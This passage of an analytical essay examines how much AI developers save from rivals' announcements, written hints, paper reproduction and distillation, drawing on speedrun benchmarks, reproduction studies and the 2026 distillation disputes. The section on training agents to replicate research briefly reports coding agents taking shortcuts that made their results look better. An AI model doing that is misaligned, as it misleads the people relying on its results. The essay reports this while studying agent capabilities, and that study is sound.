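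It is less clear whether RoseTTAFold needed less computation than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates 1.4 × 10²¹ operations for RoseTTAFold and 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. The RoseTTAFold figure assumes that each chip ran at 30% of its peak speed and implies a peak of about 30 trillion operations per second, but the V100 can reach 125 trillion on its specialised matrix circuits. At 30% of that speed, RoseTTAFold would have used 5.8 × 10²¹ operations, nearly twice as many as AlphaFold 2. That speed may well be unrealistic for this kind of network, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that the academics saved computation on the final run. Any savings were mainly in the search for a good design, and DeepMind's spending on that search is not available for comparison.

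### Reasoning models after o1

Rivals had less information about OpenAI's o1 than the GPT-3 paper had given them about GPT-3. They knew only the general idea and could try the model. DeepSeek nevertheless released R1 four months after o1-preview. Epoch AI reports that several other companies followed within months, sometimes using several times less training compute than o1. Distillation from R1 then spread the reasoning ability to more models.

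Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations for o1 and about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. This suggests that R1 needed a tenth of the compute, but the figure for o1 is a guess. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the later training for reasoning added relatively little compute. If so, the gap mostly reflects the difference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, which has little to do with what DeepSeek learned from o1. If OpenAI used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, the estimate for o1 is too low, and nobody outside the company knows by how much.

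Both numbers also leave out the cost of exploration, where knowledge of o1 would have helped the most. OpenAI had to find out that reinforcement learning could produce long, useful chains of thought, and presumably paid for many experiments that didn't work. DeepSeek could skip the experiments that tested whether the approach was worthwhile. Without figures for either company's failed experiments, we can estimate the delay well but know almost nothing about how much money DeepSeek saved.

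Epoch AI repeats a rumour, which it considers plausible, that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so Anthropic's real lag would have been longer. Epoch AI puts the time needed to pre-train a large model at about three months, so if the rumour is true, Anthropic must already have had a strong base model, and it must also have had most of the necessary software to move so fast.

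### A rumour about a famous equation

A mathematical result from September 2026 is a more recent case with unusually detailed records. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they then had a new internal model work on all the open ones.

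The rumour was wrong. It came from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him in a personal capacity. With help from several AI systems, they had proved that a solution of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down under a smooth outside force, but they had not solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's agents solved it about 88 hours after the effort began, by constructing a flow that breaks down under a smooth outside force.

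Roughly 100 of the agents had earlier worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations and proved that a breakdown can happen with no outside force. OpenAI says that this result persuaded its researchers to move agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, and that they gave these agents the Euler proof to work from. Until then, the researchers had spread their effort widely because of a rumour. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents.

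The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. There is no figure for the cost of the two mathematicians' year of work.

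What OpenAI received is in dispute. The company says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also says the two sets of proofs differ significantly. Scientific American reports that OpenAI solved the Euler problem with a completely different method from the pair's but used a similar one for Navier–Stokes. If OpenAI's account is right, the rumour gave it only a motive. After hearing what Anthropic's models had supposedly done, Sam Altman, who runs the company, said, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

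### What it is worth to know that something is possible

A demonstration can save money even if it reveals nothing about the method. In the earlier example, a problem has ten possible fixes that cost $10 million each to test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of them works. The search costs $55 million on average if one works and $100 million if none does. The overall average is $77.5 million for an even chance of success, or $155 million per success, so the search makes sense only if success is worth more than $155 million.

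Now suppose a rival shows that one of the ten works, without saying which. The expected cost of success falls to $55 million. If success is worth $100 million, the project becomes worth funding only after the announcement. The company also has more reason to continue after several failures, since they no longer suggest that the idea is hopeless. And it can spend more on running tests in parallel, which saves time.

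Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners reportedly achieved soon after the first one did. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the demonstration alone, because most AI announcements also reveal something about the method. For example, OpenAI named reinforcement learning when it announced o1, and DeepMind's talk gave the Baker laboratory five specific ideas.

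Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. Few other numerical estimates exist of how much time such knowledge can save. He found that publicity did more to speed the development of similar models than any other factor he studied, including donated compute and free software. Interest in GPT-3 surged when people began posting examples of what it could do, rather than when OpenAI published the paper. But Cottier could not separate the paper's effect from that of publicity or inside information.

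### Were the followers already close?

Followers may also match a leader's result soon after it appears because they were already close to achieving it themselves. They buy the same chips as the leader, read the same papers and often hire from the same universities. In that case the announcement saves them little, however short the delay.

In every case there is some evidence that the rival already had relevant work of its own. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". The Baker laboratory had the second-best method at the contest that AlphaFold 2 won. If Anthropic really needed only two weeks to build a reasoning model, it can't have started from nothing. OpenAI had begun training its new mathematical model four days before it heard the rumour,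 and Buckmaster says that the company apparently already had a team working on Navier–Stokes, according to Scientific American.

Rivals can also reach similar results through general progress, without trying to copy each other. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute saw such skills as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. Shared tools may make these coincidences even more common. Scientific American describes two research teams that used the same AI model and reached overlapping results about two weeks after one of them first had the idea.

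Separating these explanations would take several kinds of evidence, the most useful being dated records of what the follower was doing before the announcement, such as experiment logs and chip reservations. If the follower was already running the right experiments at large scale, the announcement probably saved it weeks. If it changed direction or moved a large share of its chips the following week, the saving was probably much larger. The Navier–Stokes case comes closest to this standard, but OpenAI itself is the main source for the dates and motives.

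Cottier estimates that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing the paper on it. In those seven months, when rivals had to work without news of the result, no other developer is known to have built an equally good model. DeepMind built one in the seven months after publication. This is modest evidence that the news mattered, but chips were also getting cheaper and DeepMind's own project was under way throughout both periods.

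Similarities in method help show whether details leaked, but not whether the leader's demonstration influenced the follower. OPT-175B has the same number of layers as GPT-3 because Meta copied that number. But a follower that knew only that the goal was possible might use a completely different method and still have decided to start because of the leader's demonstration.

The Baker laboratory had been improving its method for years, then made a large jump within six months of hearing DeepMind's outline. The timing was probably not a coincidence, but we can't tell how much of the jump came from the five ideas and how much from knowing that they worked. Separating the two would require an experiment that gives similar teams different amounts of information. *ReproBAIT* (2026) does this with coding agents, which receive either the abstract or the full paper for a biological AI tool.

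## How much of a known improvement can be rebuilt from a written hint?

Researchers can measure how much a description helps by holding the task fixed and varying only how much the recipient knows. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), at Meta and the University of Edinburgh, did this in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*. They tested AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and revise it after seeing the results.

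### The speedrunning benchmark

The tasks come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model with 124 million weights as quickly as possible. Contestants use one machine with eight H100 chips and train until the model's loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. Between mid-2024 and May 2025 they cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than 3. Each record builds on the one before, and every record's training script is public.

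In the benchmark, an agent receives the script for one record and tries to match the next. There are 19 such steps. Zhao and colleagues left out one record because its whole gain came from upgrading a software library. The agent works with no hint, or with one or more of these:

- pseudocode, which outlines the new code without being runnable;
- a description of the change in ordinary prose;
- a "mini-paper" that presents the change as a research paper would.

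DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them. The score is the fraction of speedup recovered:

(old time − agent's time) ÷ (old time − new record)

Suppose the old script takes 300 seconds, the new record takes 240 and the agent's version takes 276. The agent has saved 24 of the 60 seconds that the record saved, so it scores 0.4. An agent scores 0 if it changes nothing and below 0 if it makes the script slower. The compute multiplier is 1.25 for the human improvement and about 1.09 for the agent's version.

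Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five ways of organising the search, such as making every attempt independently or repeatedly improving the best attempt so far. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the speedup on average. The best agent used OpenAI's o3-mini and recovered about 40% with pseudocode and 46% with all three hints. The table averages results over the five search methods.

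| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 41% | 13% | 19% | 13% |
| Prose description | 20% | 7% | 16% | 9% |
| Mini-paper | 16% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| Pseudocode and prose | 33% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| All three | 36% | 34% | 20% | 23% |

The 46% slightly overstates the result, because only one of the five search methods reached it. With the other four, o3-mini did worse with all three hints than with pseudocode alone. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and produced broken code, but it did much better with all three.

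o3-mini recovered two and a half times as much of the improvement from pseudocode as from a mini-paper about the same change. The other three models showed no such gap, so this result is not enough to conclude that papers are a poor way to pass on design knowledge. But a model that struggles to turn prose into code gains a lot from a hint that has already been partly turned into code.

More documentation didn't help either. One record came from switching to FlexAttention, a software tool for writing fast versions of the attention mechanism. The tool came out in August 2024, so the models may not have known about it. Zhao and colleagues gave the agents a blog post that explained it with examples, but the fraction recovered fell from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for R1. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, describes the human contribution to this record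 as essentially moving the code to FlexAttention, which made training 30% faster.

The most discouraging result came when o3-mini had to build on its own code. Starting from the original script with all three hints, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup. It then recovered only about 20% of the second, compared with 60% when it started from the human record, and none of the third. Each hint describes a change to the leader's code, so it probably becomes less useful as the recipient's code diverges from the leader's. Most real recipients start with their own code, so the tests that start from the human record overstate how much they would recover.

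### Newer agents

All four models date from early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. The closest recent equivalent is *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which also compares the same agents with and without expert advice. Its 26 tasks involve writing GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's core calculations on a chip. The advice covers the algorithm, data movement and low-level tricks, but leaves out the expert's code and exact settings.

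One task uses Muon, a method from the speedrun for adjusting a model's weights. The obvious program updates a large rectangular matrix five times. An agent given the advice learns that it can do most of the computation on smaller square matrices and update the rectangular one only twice.

Three of the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced correct programs for every task, with and without advice. Advice raised their average speedup over a common baseline from 1.69 times to 2.49 times, which is about 1.5 times what the agents achieved alone. The gain for a whole training run would be smaller, since each kernel is only one part of it. Li and colleagues also chose tasks where experts had found ways to reduce computation or data movement, so there was more to gain from advice than in a random sample of tasks.

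Even with the advice, the agents did not fully implement the expert designs. Another language model graded their code on how fully it implemented each design's important features, giving credit for good alternatives. The average score across the study's five models rose from 57 out of 100 without the advice to 70 with it. Implementation is therefore still an obstacle, but it no longer makes the hint useless.

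Strong agents can also make much of a known improvement without hints. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a different track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents had no internet access and no description of the winning methods, although they knew something better existed. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.5 only 8%.

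These figures are not directly comparable with the older benchmark's "less than 20%" because they cover many improvements at once, the agents had days to work, and each figure comes from a model's best run. Still, a hint can't add much to the final result of an agent that recovers 82% without one, though it could save a lot of time. Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap after one day and needed more than eight days to reach 82%, so a good description of the human record might have saved it most of a week.

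In Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench*, Codex, Claude Code and a system called Autoresearch recovered only 9.3% of human progress on a set of speedrun problems. They used most of their compute to adjust settings and rarely tried new algorithms. This result is much closer to GPT-5.5's than to Fable 5's, so how much a hint helps now depends heavily on which agent receives it.

What an agent can read also matters. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could look at other contestants' submissions, and both beat the then human record of 2,990 steps. In a later run without internet access, GPT-5.5 got no lower than 3,234 steps. Reading other people's work probably explains part of the difference, but it is impossible to say how much, because the two agents in the earlier experiment used about 14,000 chip-hours between them and GPT-5.5's later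 run used roughly 200.

Human contestants rely on other people's ideas too. METR classified all 77 records up to March 2026, by which point training time had fallen 31-fold, to 1.43 minutes. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the competition a factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, where multipliers add, direct borrowing accounts for more than half of the improvement and invention for about a seventh. Inventions became more common as the contestants caught up with published research, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones.

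### Reproducing whole papers

A speedrun hint covers one change to one script, but a paper usually describes a whole experiment. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, measures whether agents can rebuild 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. According to The Decoder, agents may search the internet but may not look at the authors' code. They have twelve hours to write their own code, including a script that runs all the experiments. A language model then checks the work against more than 8,300 criteria. The best agent in the original tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21%. Researchers with machine-learning PhDs did better on a subset of the papers.

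Agents now score far higher, but on an easier version of the test, which grades their code without requiring it to run and produce the paper's results. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported scores on this version of 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Fable 5. These scores are good evidence that agents can turn a paper into plausible code, but weaker evidence that the code works as the paper reports.

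Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested for the results themselves. They took 100 papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2025 and chose one central result from each. The agent had to reproduce that result within a set tolerance, using the paper and whatever its authors had released. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best agent overall, succeeded with:

- 41% of papers whose authors had released code, data and weights;
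- 27% of papers without weights, where the agent had to train the model itself;
- 12% of papers without code, where the agent had to write the method from the description.

The best result for papers without code was 15%, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and those models would probably do better. The lack of code may not explain the whole decline from 41% to 12%, because the three groups contain different papers and the ones without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. The speedrun benchmark avoids this problem because each hint applies to the same 19 steps.

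More computing power would not have helped much, because unsuccessful attempts used on average only 29% of the chip time available to them. The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. For experiments of this size, it costs very little to find out whether an agent can use a paper. The average run cost about $12, and counting failed runs, each reproduced result cost $66.

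Developers can also train agents to make better use of written design knowledge. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion weights, on 242 tasks, each of which was to reproduce a figure from a machine-learning paper. Faraday could hand programming work to GPT-5.5. On tasks from scientific papers outside its training set, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone in 60% of cases. Its average score was only 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's, but Faraday is far smaller than GPT-5.5.

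Falck and colleagues describe a paper as a lossy compression of the research behind it, so some information can't be recovered. Faraday seems to outperform the other agents because it handles this missing information better. It was more likely than they were to build the mechanism a paper describes, and less likely to take shortcuts that made its results look better. But each task allowed only an hour on a seventh of one chip, so many of the reproductions were scaled-down versions of the original experiments.

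In a much larger exercise, 1,221 volunteers used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from a 2026 conference over 19 days. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, a summary by Abid, reports that at least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, but only 12% (266) were reproduced in full. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Because teams disagreed this often, one failed attempt is weak evidence that a paper's method doesn't work.

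Human researchers often fail too. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the machine-learning researcher Edward Raff reported in 2019 that he had tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and had succeeded with 162, or 64%. At that success rate, if every attempt costs the same, each working method costs a recipient about 1.6 times as much as a single attempt. Raff chose which papers to reproduce, so they are not a random sample. His success rate is also not directly comparable with the agents' 12–15%, because the papers, time limits and definitions of success differ.

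Salunkhe and colleagues cite several studies that blame failed reproductions on missing code, missing data and vague descriptions of experiments. Some of the missing detail may be tacit knowledge. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* raises another possibility, that a result sometimes depends on a bug in the original code. The authors then can't describe what made their method work, because they don't know. Someone rebuilding the method from even an honest paper would miss a benefit that they would have gotten from the code.

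### From small tests to frontier development

These tests give a reasonable idea of how well a recipient can turn a description of a self-contained technique into working code, but they are a poor guide to what a frontier developer would save overall, partly because mistakes in the tests waste so few resources.

Training a speedrun model for three minutes on eight chips costs about 80 cents at $2 per chip-hour, so if a hint leaves out a setting, the agent can try twenty values. Trying a single learning rate in post-training cost the Olmo 3 team about $18,000 at the same chip price. Filling in the gaps in a vague description could therefore be a large part of the absorption cost at the frontier, where an exact setting could be worth much more than in the speedrun.

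The fraction of the speedup an agent recovers also isn't the fraction of development cost it saves. An agent that recovers 40% in its allotted time might get the rest with another day's work, or never. METR (2026) estimated in July that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. On that estimate, getting from 300 seconds to 240 takes about 22 improvements of 1% and costs about $55,000. An agent that recovers 40% of that speedup stops at 276 seconds, after about eight such improvements, worth around $21,000. An average run in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark took ten hours on eight chips, or $160 of chip time. The $21,000 is probably too high for the early records, when easy improvements were still available, but the saving would be large even if that figure were ten times too high.

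Some speedrun ideas also work in much larger models. Muon, for example, was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. But GPT-3 was already about 1,400 times the size of the speedrun model, and METR warns that what matters for a model with 124 million weights may be very different from what matters above 100 billion. A recipient that gets a technique working at small scale still has to pay for larger tests, unless it also gets the leader's results at that scale.

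Memorisation is harder to correct for. The speedrun's winning scripts are public, and newer models were probably trained on some of them. Prime Intellect's agents found no fundamentally new methods, and their successful ones all resembled published work. An agent "without hints" may therefore have already learned the hint in training, in which case the tests understate how much it would help a recipient that had never seen the information. A frontier developer's unpublished methods would be new to agents, so agents might do much worse on them without help than Fable 5 did on the speedrun, and hints might help correspondingly more.

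The hints in the speedrun benchmark are unusually good. Zhao and colleagues had the finished code and could check that each hint described exactly the change that produced the record. Companies have reasons to leave details out of their published reports, as DeepSeek did in its report on R1. A stolen memo or a conversation with a former employee could also be incomplete, and might describe an idea that the leading company has since abandoned.

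The speedrun also runs on a single machine. An agent could score 100% on every test described here without ever dealing with the kind of hardware failures that kept interrupting Meta's training of OPT-175B.

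## What does access to a rival's model save?

A developer given a written hint still has to build what the hint describes, but one with access to a rival's finished model can skip more of the work. It can improve a model it already has by training it on the rival model's outputs, which is called distillation. It can also obtain the weights, which are a complete model, if the owner has published them or somebody has stolen them. Either way, the developer learns little about how the rival built the model.

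### How distillation passes on a skill

Suppose a developer wants its model to solve competition mathematics problems. It would:

1. collect a large set of problems;
2. have a stronger "teacher" model solve them, and store the solutions;
3. discard solutions that are wrong or badly written;
4. train its own "student" model to predict the stored text, one token at a time.

In the last step, the student receives a problem and the beginning of the teacher's solution, and predicts the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the student's weights to make the token that the teacher wrote more likely. After training on many thousands of solutions, the student begins to write similar steps for problems that were not in its training data.

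Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, usually takes far less computation than developing the same skill through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model has to find a good solution by itself before it can earn a reward, and a long attempt may earn only one score at the end, whereas distillation trains it on every token of a solution that already works. But the developer doesn't find out which data, rewards or settings produced the rival's model.

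The original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, gives the student more information than text alone because it uses the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token. The teacher might have rated one word at 60% and another at 35%, but its text shows only the word it picked. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't reveal these probabilities. Outsiders can only train on the text, so he prefers to call this "synthetic data".

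*The Distillation Game* (2026) measures how much a student model gains from training on a teacher model's reasoning as well as its answers. The researchers trained a small Llama model with 3 billion weights on outputs from three commercial models, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
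|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The student's starting scores were so low that it probably wasn't answering in the required format, so some of the improvement may come from learning that format. Still, on the school problems, training on the reasoning raised scores about 50 points more than training on the answers alone. On the competition problems the difference was only 1 to 5 points, perhaps because such a small model can't follow harder reasoning. Summaries of the reasoning helped less than the full text. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing customers Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation.

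A model's outputs reveal a little about its design. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates the smallest number of weights a model could have from how much well-known text it has memorised. The estimated minimum is 217 billion for GPT-5.3 and 111 billion for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The similar minimums may mean that OpenAI improved its models mainly through better methods and data instead of making them larger. But the true sizes could be larger than these minimums, and the architecture remains unknown.

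### How much computation distillation saves

Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, calculated that making a small model by distillation is over 2,000 times as efficient as training one from scratch. They estimated the number of operations that distillation requires as

2 × teacher's weights × tokens + 6 × student's weights × tokens

Wani and colleagues' estimate of the computation needed for distillation has one term for the teacher model to write solutions and another for the student model to train on them. Their example is a model with 8 billion weights that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on outputs from R1. They estimate that this distillation took 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations, which would cost about $1,200 at $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training Qwen3-8B took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about $2.5 million.

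The comparison is misleading because the student is Qwen3-8B with some extra training. DeepSeek avoided the $2.5 million only because Alibaba had already published the weights, so most of the 2,000-fold saving came from having those weights. If pre-training is counted, the distilled model took about 0.05% more computation than the ordinary one.

A better measure of distillation's value is how much more pre-training an ordinary model would need to match the student's score. Epoch AI made this comparison for several students that DeepSeek had based on Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models. An ordinary model would have needed several times the pre-training compute to match them on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and multiple orders of magnitude more on MATH. The table gives the students' scores on both tests and on AIME, the olympiad qualifier that OpenAI used to demonstrate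 o1.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. It did worse on GPQA than the table suggests, because guessing among the four options would score 25%. R1 scored 46.5 points above that level, and the smallest student scored only 8.8 points above it. The largest student looks almost as big as R1 because the table counts only the weights used for each token. It needs nearly as much computation per token as R1 but far less memory, because R1 has 685 billion weights in total.

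The same amount of distillation can be worth very different amounts of compute on different tests. Suppose that ten times as much pre-training compute raises an ordinary model's score by b points, and that distillation raises it by g points. If each further tenfold increase adds the same number of points, distillation is worth a compute multiplier of

10^(g ÷ b)

As a hypothetical example, a gain of 15 points on a test where b is 5 corresponds to a multiplier of 1,000, while a gain of 10 points where b is 15 corresponds to a multiplier of 4.6. Very large multipliers therefore tend to appear on tests where ordinary pre-training raises scores slowly and a small set of good examples raises them quickly.

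A few hundred thousand worked solutions can probably cover most of the methods that competition mathematics requires, but they can't cover the facts a model needs for questions about law, chemistry and history. A distilled model has to learn these facts in pre-training and needs enough weights to store them. Epoch AI also warns that developers may optimise distilled models for particular benchmarks. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse than its larger ones at recalling facts.

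There is little evidence on how much access to a rival's model saves across a wide range of tasks. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on about a sixth as many tokens, which took about a sixth of the training operations. Epoch AI treats this factor of six as the most that distillation could have contributed, because the Olmo 3 team made many other improvements.

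Some of this saving also came from moving computation elsewhere. According to Lambert, the team used millions of chip-hours on a supercomputer and rented machines to generate synthetic data, while the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 1.4 million chip-hours to train. The hours are not directly comparable because the chips differ, but generating the data clearly took a lot of computation. A company that buys outputs from a rival pays for this computation with each purchase and doesn't need its own chips to generate the data. Lambert considers this one of the main attractions of distillation for companies that can't get enough chips.

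Epoch AI's other example is GPT-5-mini. It thinks GPT-5 may have several times as many weights, yet people comparing the two models' answers preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI owns both models and can use the teacher model's probabilities and hidden reasoning, which rivals can't. From these examples, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make training several times as efficient, even across a broad set of tasks. It calls the evidence weak, and the examples measure different things, since one shows a reduction in tokens and the other a reduction in weights.

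The saving also depends on what the student's developer would have done otherwise. Wani and colleagues report that a distilled Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 49% on GPQA, while an ordinary Llama with 70 billion weights, which took almost nine times as much computation to pre-train, scored 46.7%. But the ordinary Llama had not learned to reason at length. A developer that could teach its own model to do so would reduce its computation by less than a factor of nine by distilling.

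### Why reinforcement learning is still necessary

In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn mostly from its own attempts, because they show the mistakes it makes and the good solutions it can already reach. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model's text can't replace them.

A rival's outputs are most useful just before reinforcement learning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that developers use around a million examples to get a model reasoning, then improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning. A few good examples help most in a field where the developer has none of its own, such as research-level physics. Without them, its model might never solve a problem and so never receive a reward. Developers can also use a rival's model to write tasks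 or grade attempts, although Lambert thinks grading with the most expensive models would cost too much and improve the results only slightly.

After the initial examples, the developer still has to generate and filter more data, then do extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as this later training accounts for more of a model's performance.

The price of a rival model's outputs is only part of the absorption cost, which also includes experiments to find out which teacher model and which examples work. Researchers have often found that text from a particular teacher makes the student model worse, and the strongest teacher is often not the best one. The Olmo team and others have struggled to update their training recipes to use the strongest models as teachers.

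A distilled model can sometimes outperform the model it was trained from. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was better than the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes this largely to distillation from Opus within the company. This is a partial exception to the idea that distillation can't advance the frontier, but Anthropic had full access to Opus and could combine distillation with newer methods.

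### The disputes of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude's outputs in breach of its terms. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's exchanges included reasoning and grading tasks, while the other two companies focused on coding and using software tools. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic wrote that the companies' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but didn't estimate how large a part.

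Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. This is enough to make a meaningful difference, since Olmo 3's dataset for the first stage of post-training had 20 billion. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the data would cost only about $2 million to $6 million, while MiniMax alone spent $141 million on research compute in a year.

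Lambert calls the effect on DeepSeek negligible, and he is probably right that its 150,000 exchanges did little for its main models. DeepSeek used some of them for grading and others to write acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. If every exchange had been a good example, together they could have been enough to teach a skill. On Lambert's assumptions they total between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, close to the roughly 4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to pass R1's reasoning on to the Qwen models.

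In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a much stronger claim in a joint cybersecurity advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). They accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of making distillation the "core" of their development strategy, and said it significantly shortened development and reduced the cost of training a frontier model. *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, a summary of the announcement in Intelligence Community News, lists compute, electricity and foundational research among the costs avoided. The advisory doesn't estimate how much money, compute or time was saved.

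Some of its details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but both came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released the original V3 and R1 by January 2025. The list may refer to later versions of V3 and R1. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected it.

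The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure does omit that cost, but DeepSeek may have paid little for the data. At $15 per million tokens, all the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would cost less than $60,000, or about 1% of $5.6 million. DeepSeek may have used other companies' models much more than Anthropic's. The price of the outputs is also a poor measure of how much they saved DeepSeek, because the teacher model's owner had already paid to develop the skill.

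The Chinese embassy called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks in July, Chinese officials had answered similar complaints by defending distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. A Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), first reported the talks in November, drawing on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

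The investigation also reports disagreement about how much distillation contributed. A US official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert doesn't consider it crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training, and doubts anyone could easily measure its effect in months.

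A developer could measure the saving by training the same model twice, once with the rival's outputs and once without, but no company involved has published such a test. The research budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai don't show the saving either, because they mostly cover the period before the distillation that the agencies describe. The available evidence fits a description of distillation as "one factor among several" better than "core", because a company using the known methods still has to do most of the pre-training and reinforcement learning itself. Distillation may still have saved some companies months in coding and other skills where they were far behind.

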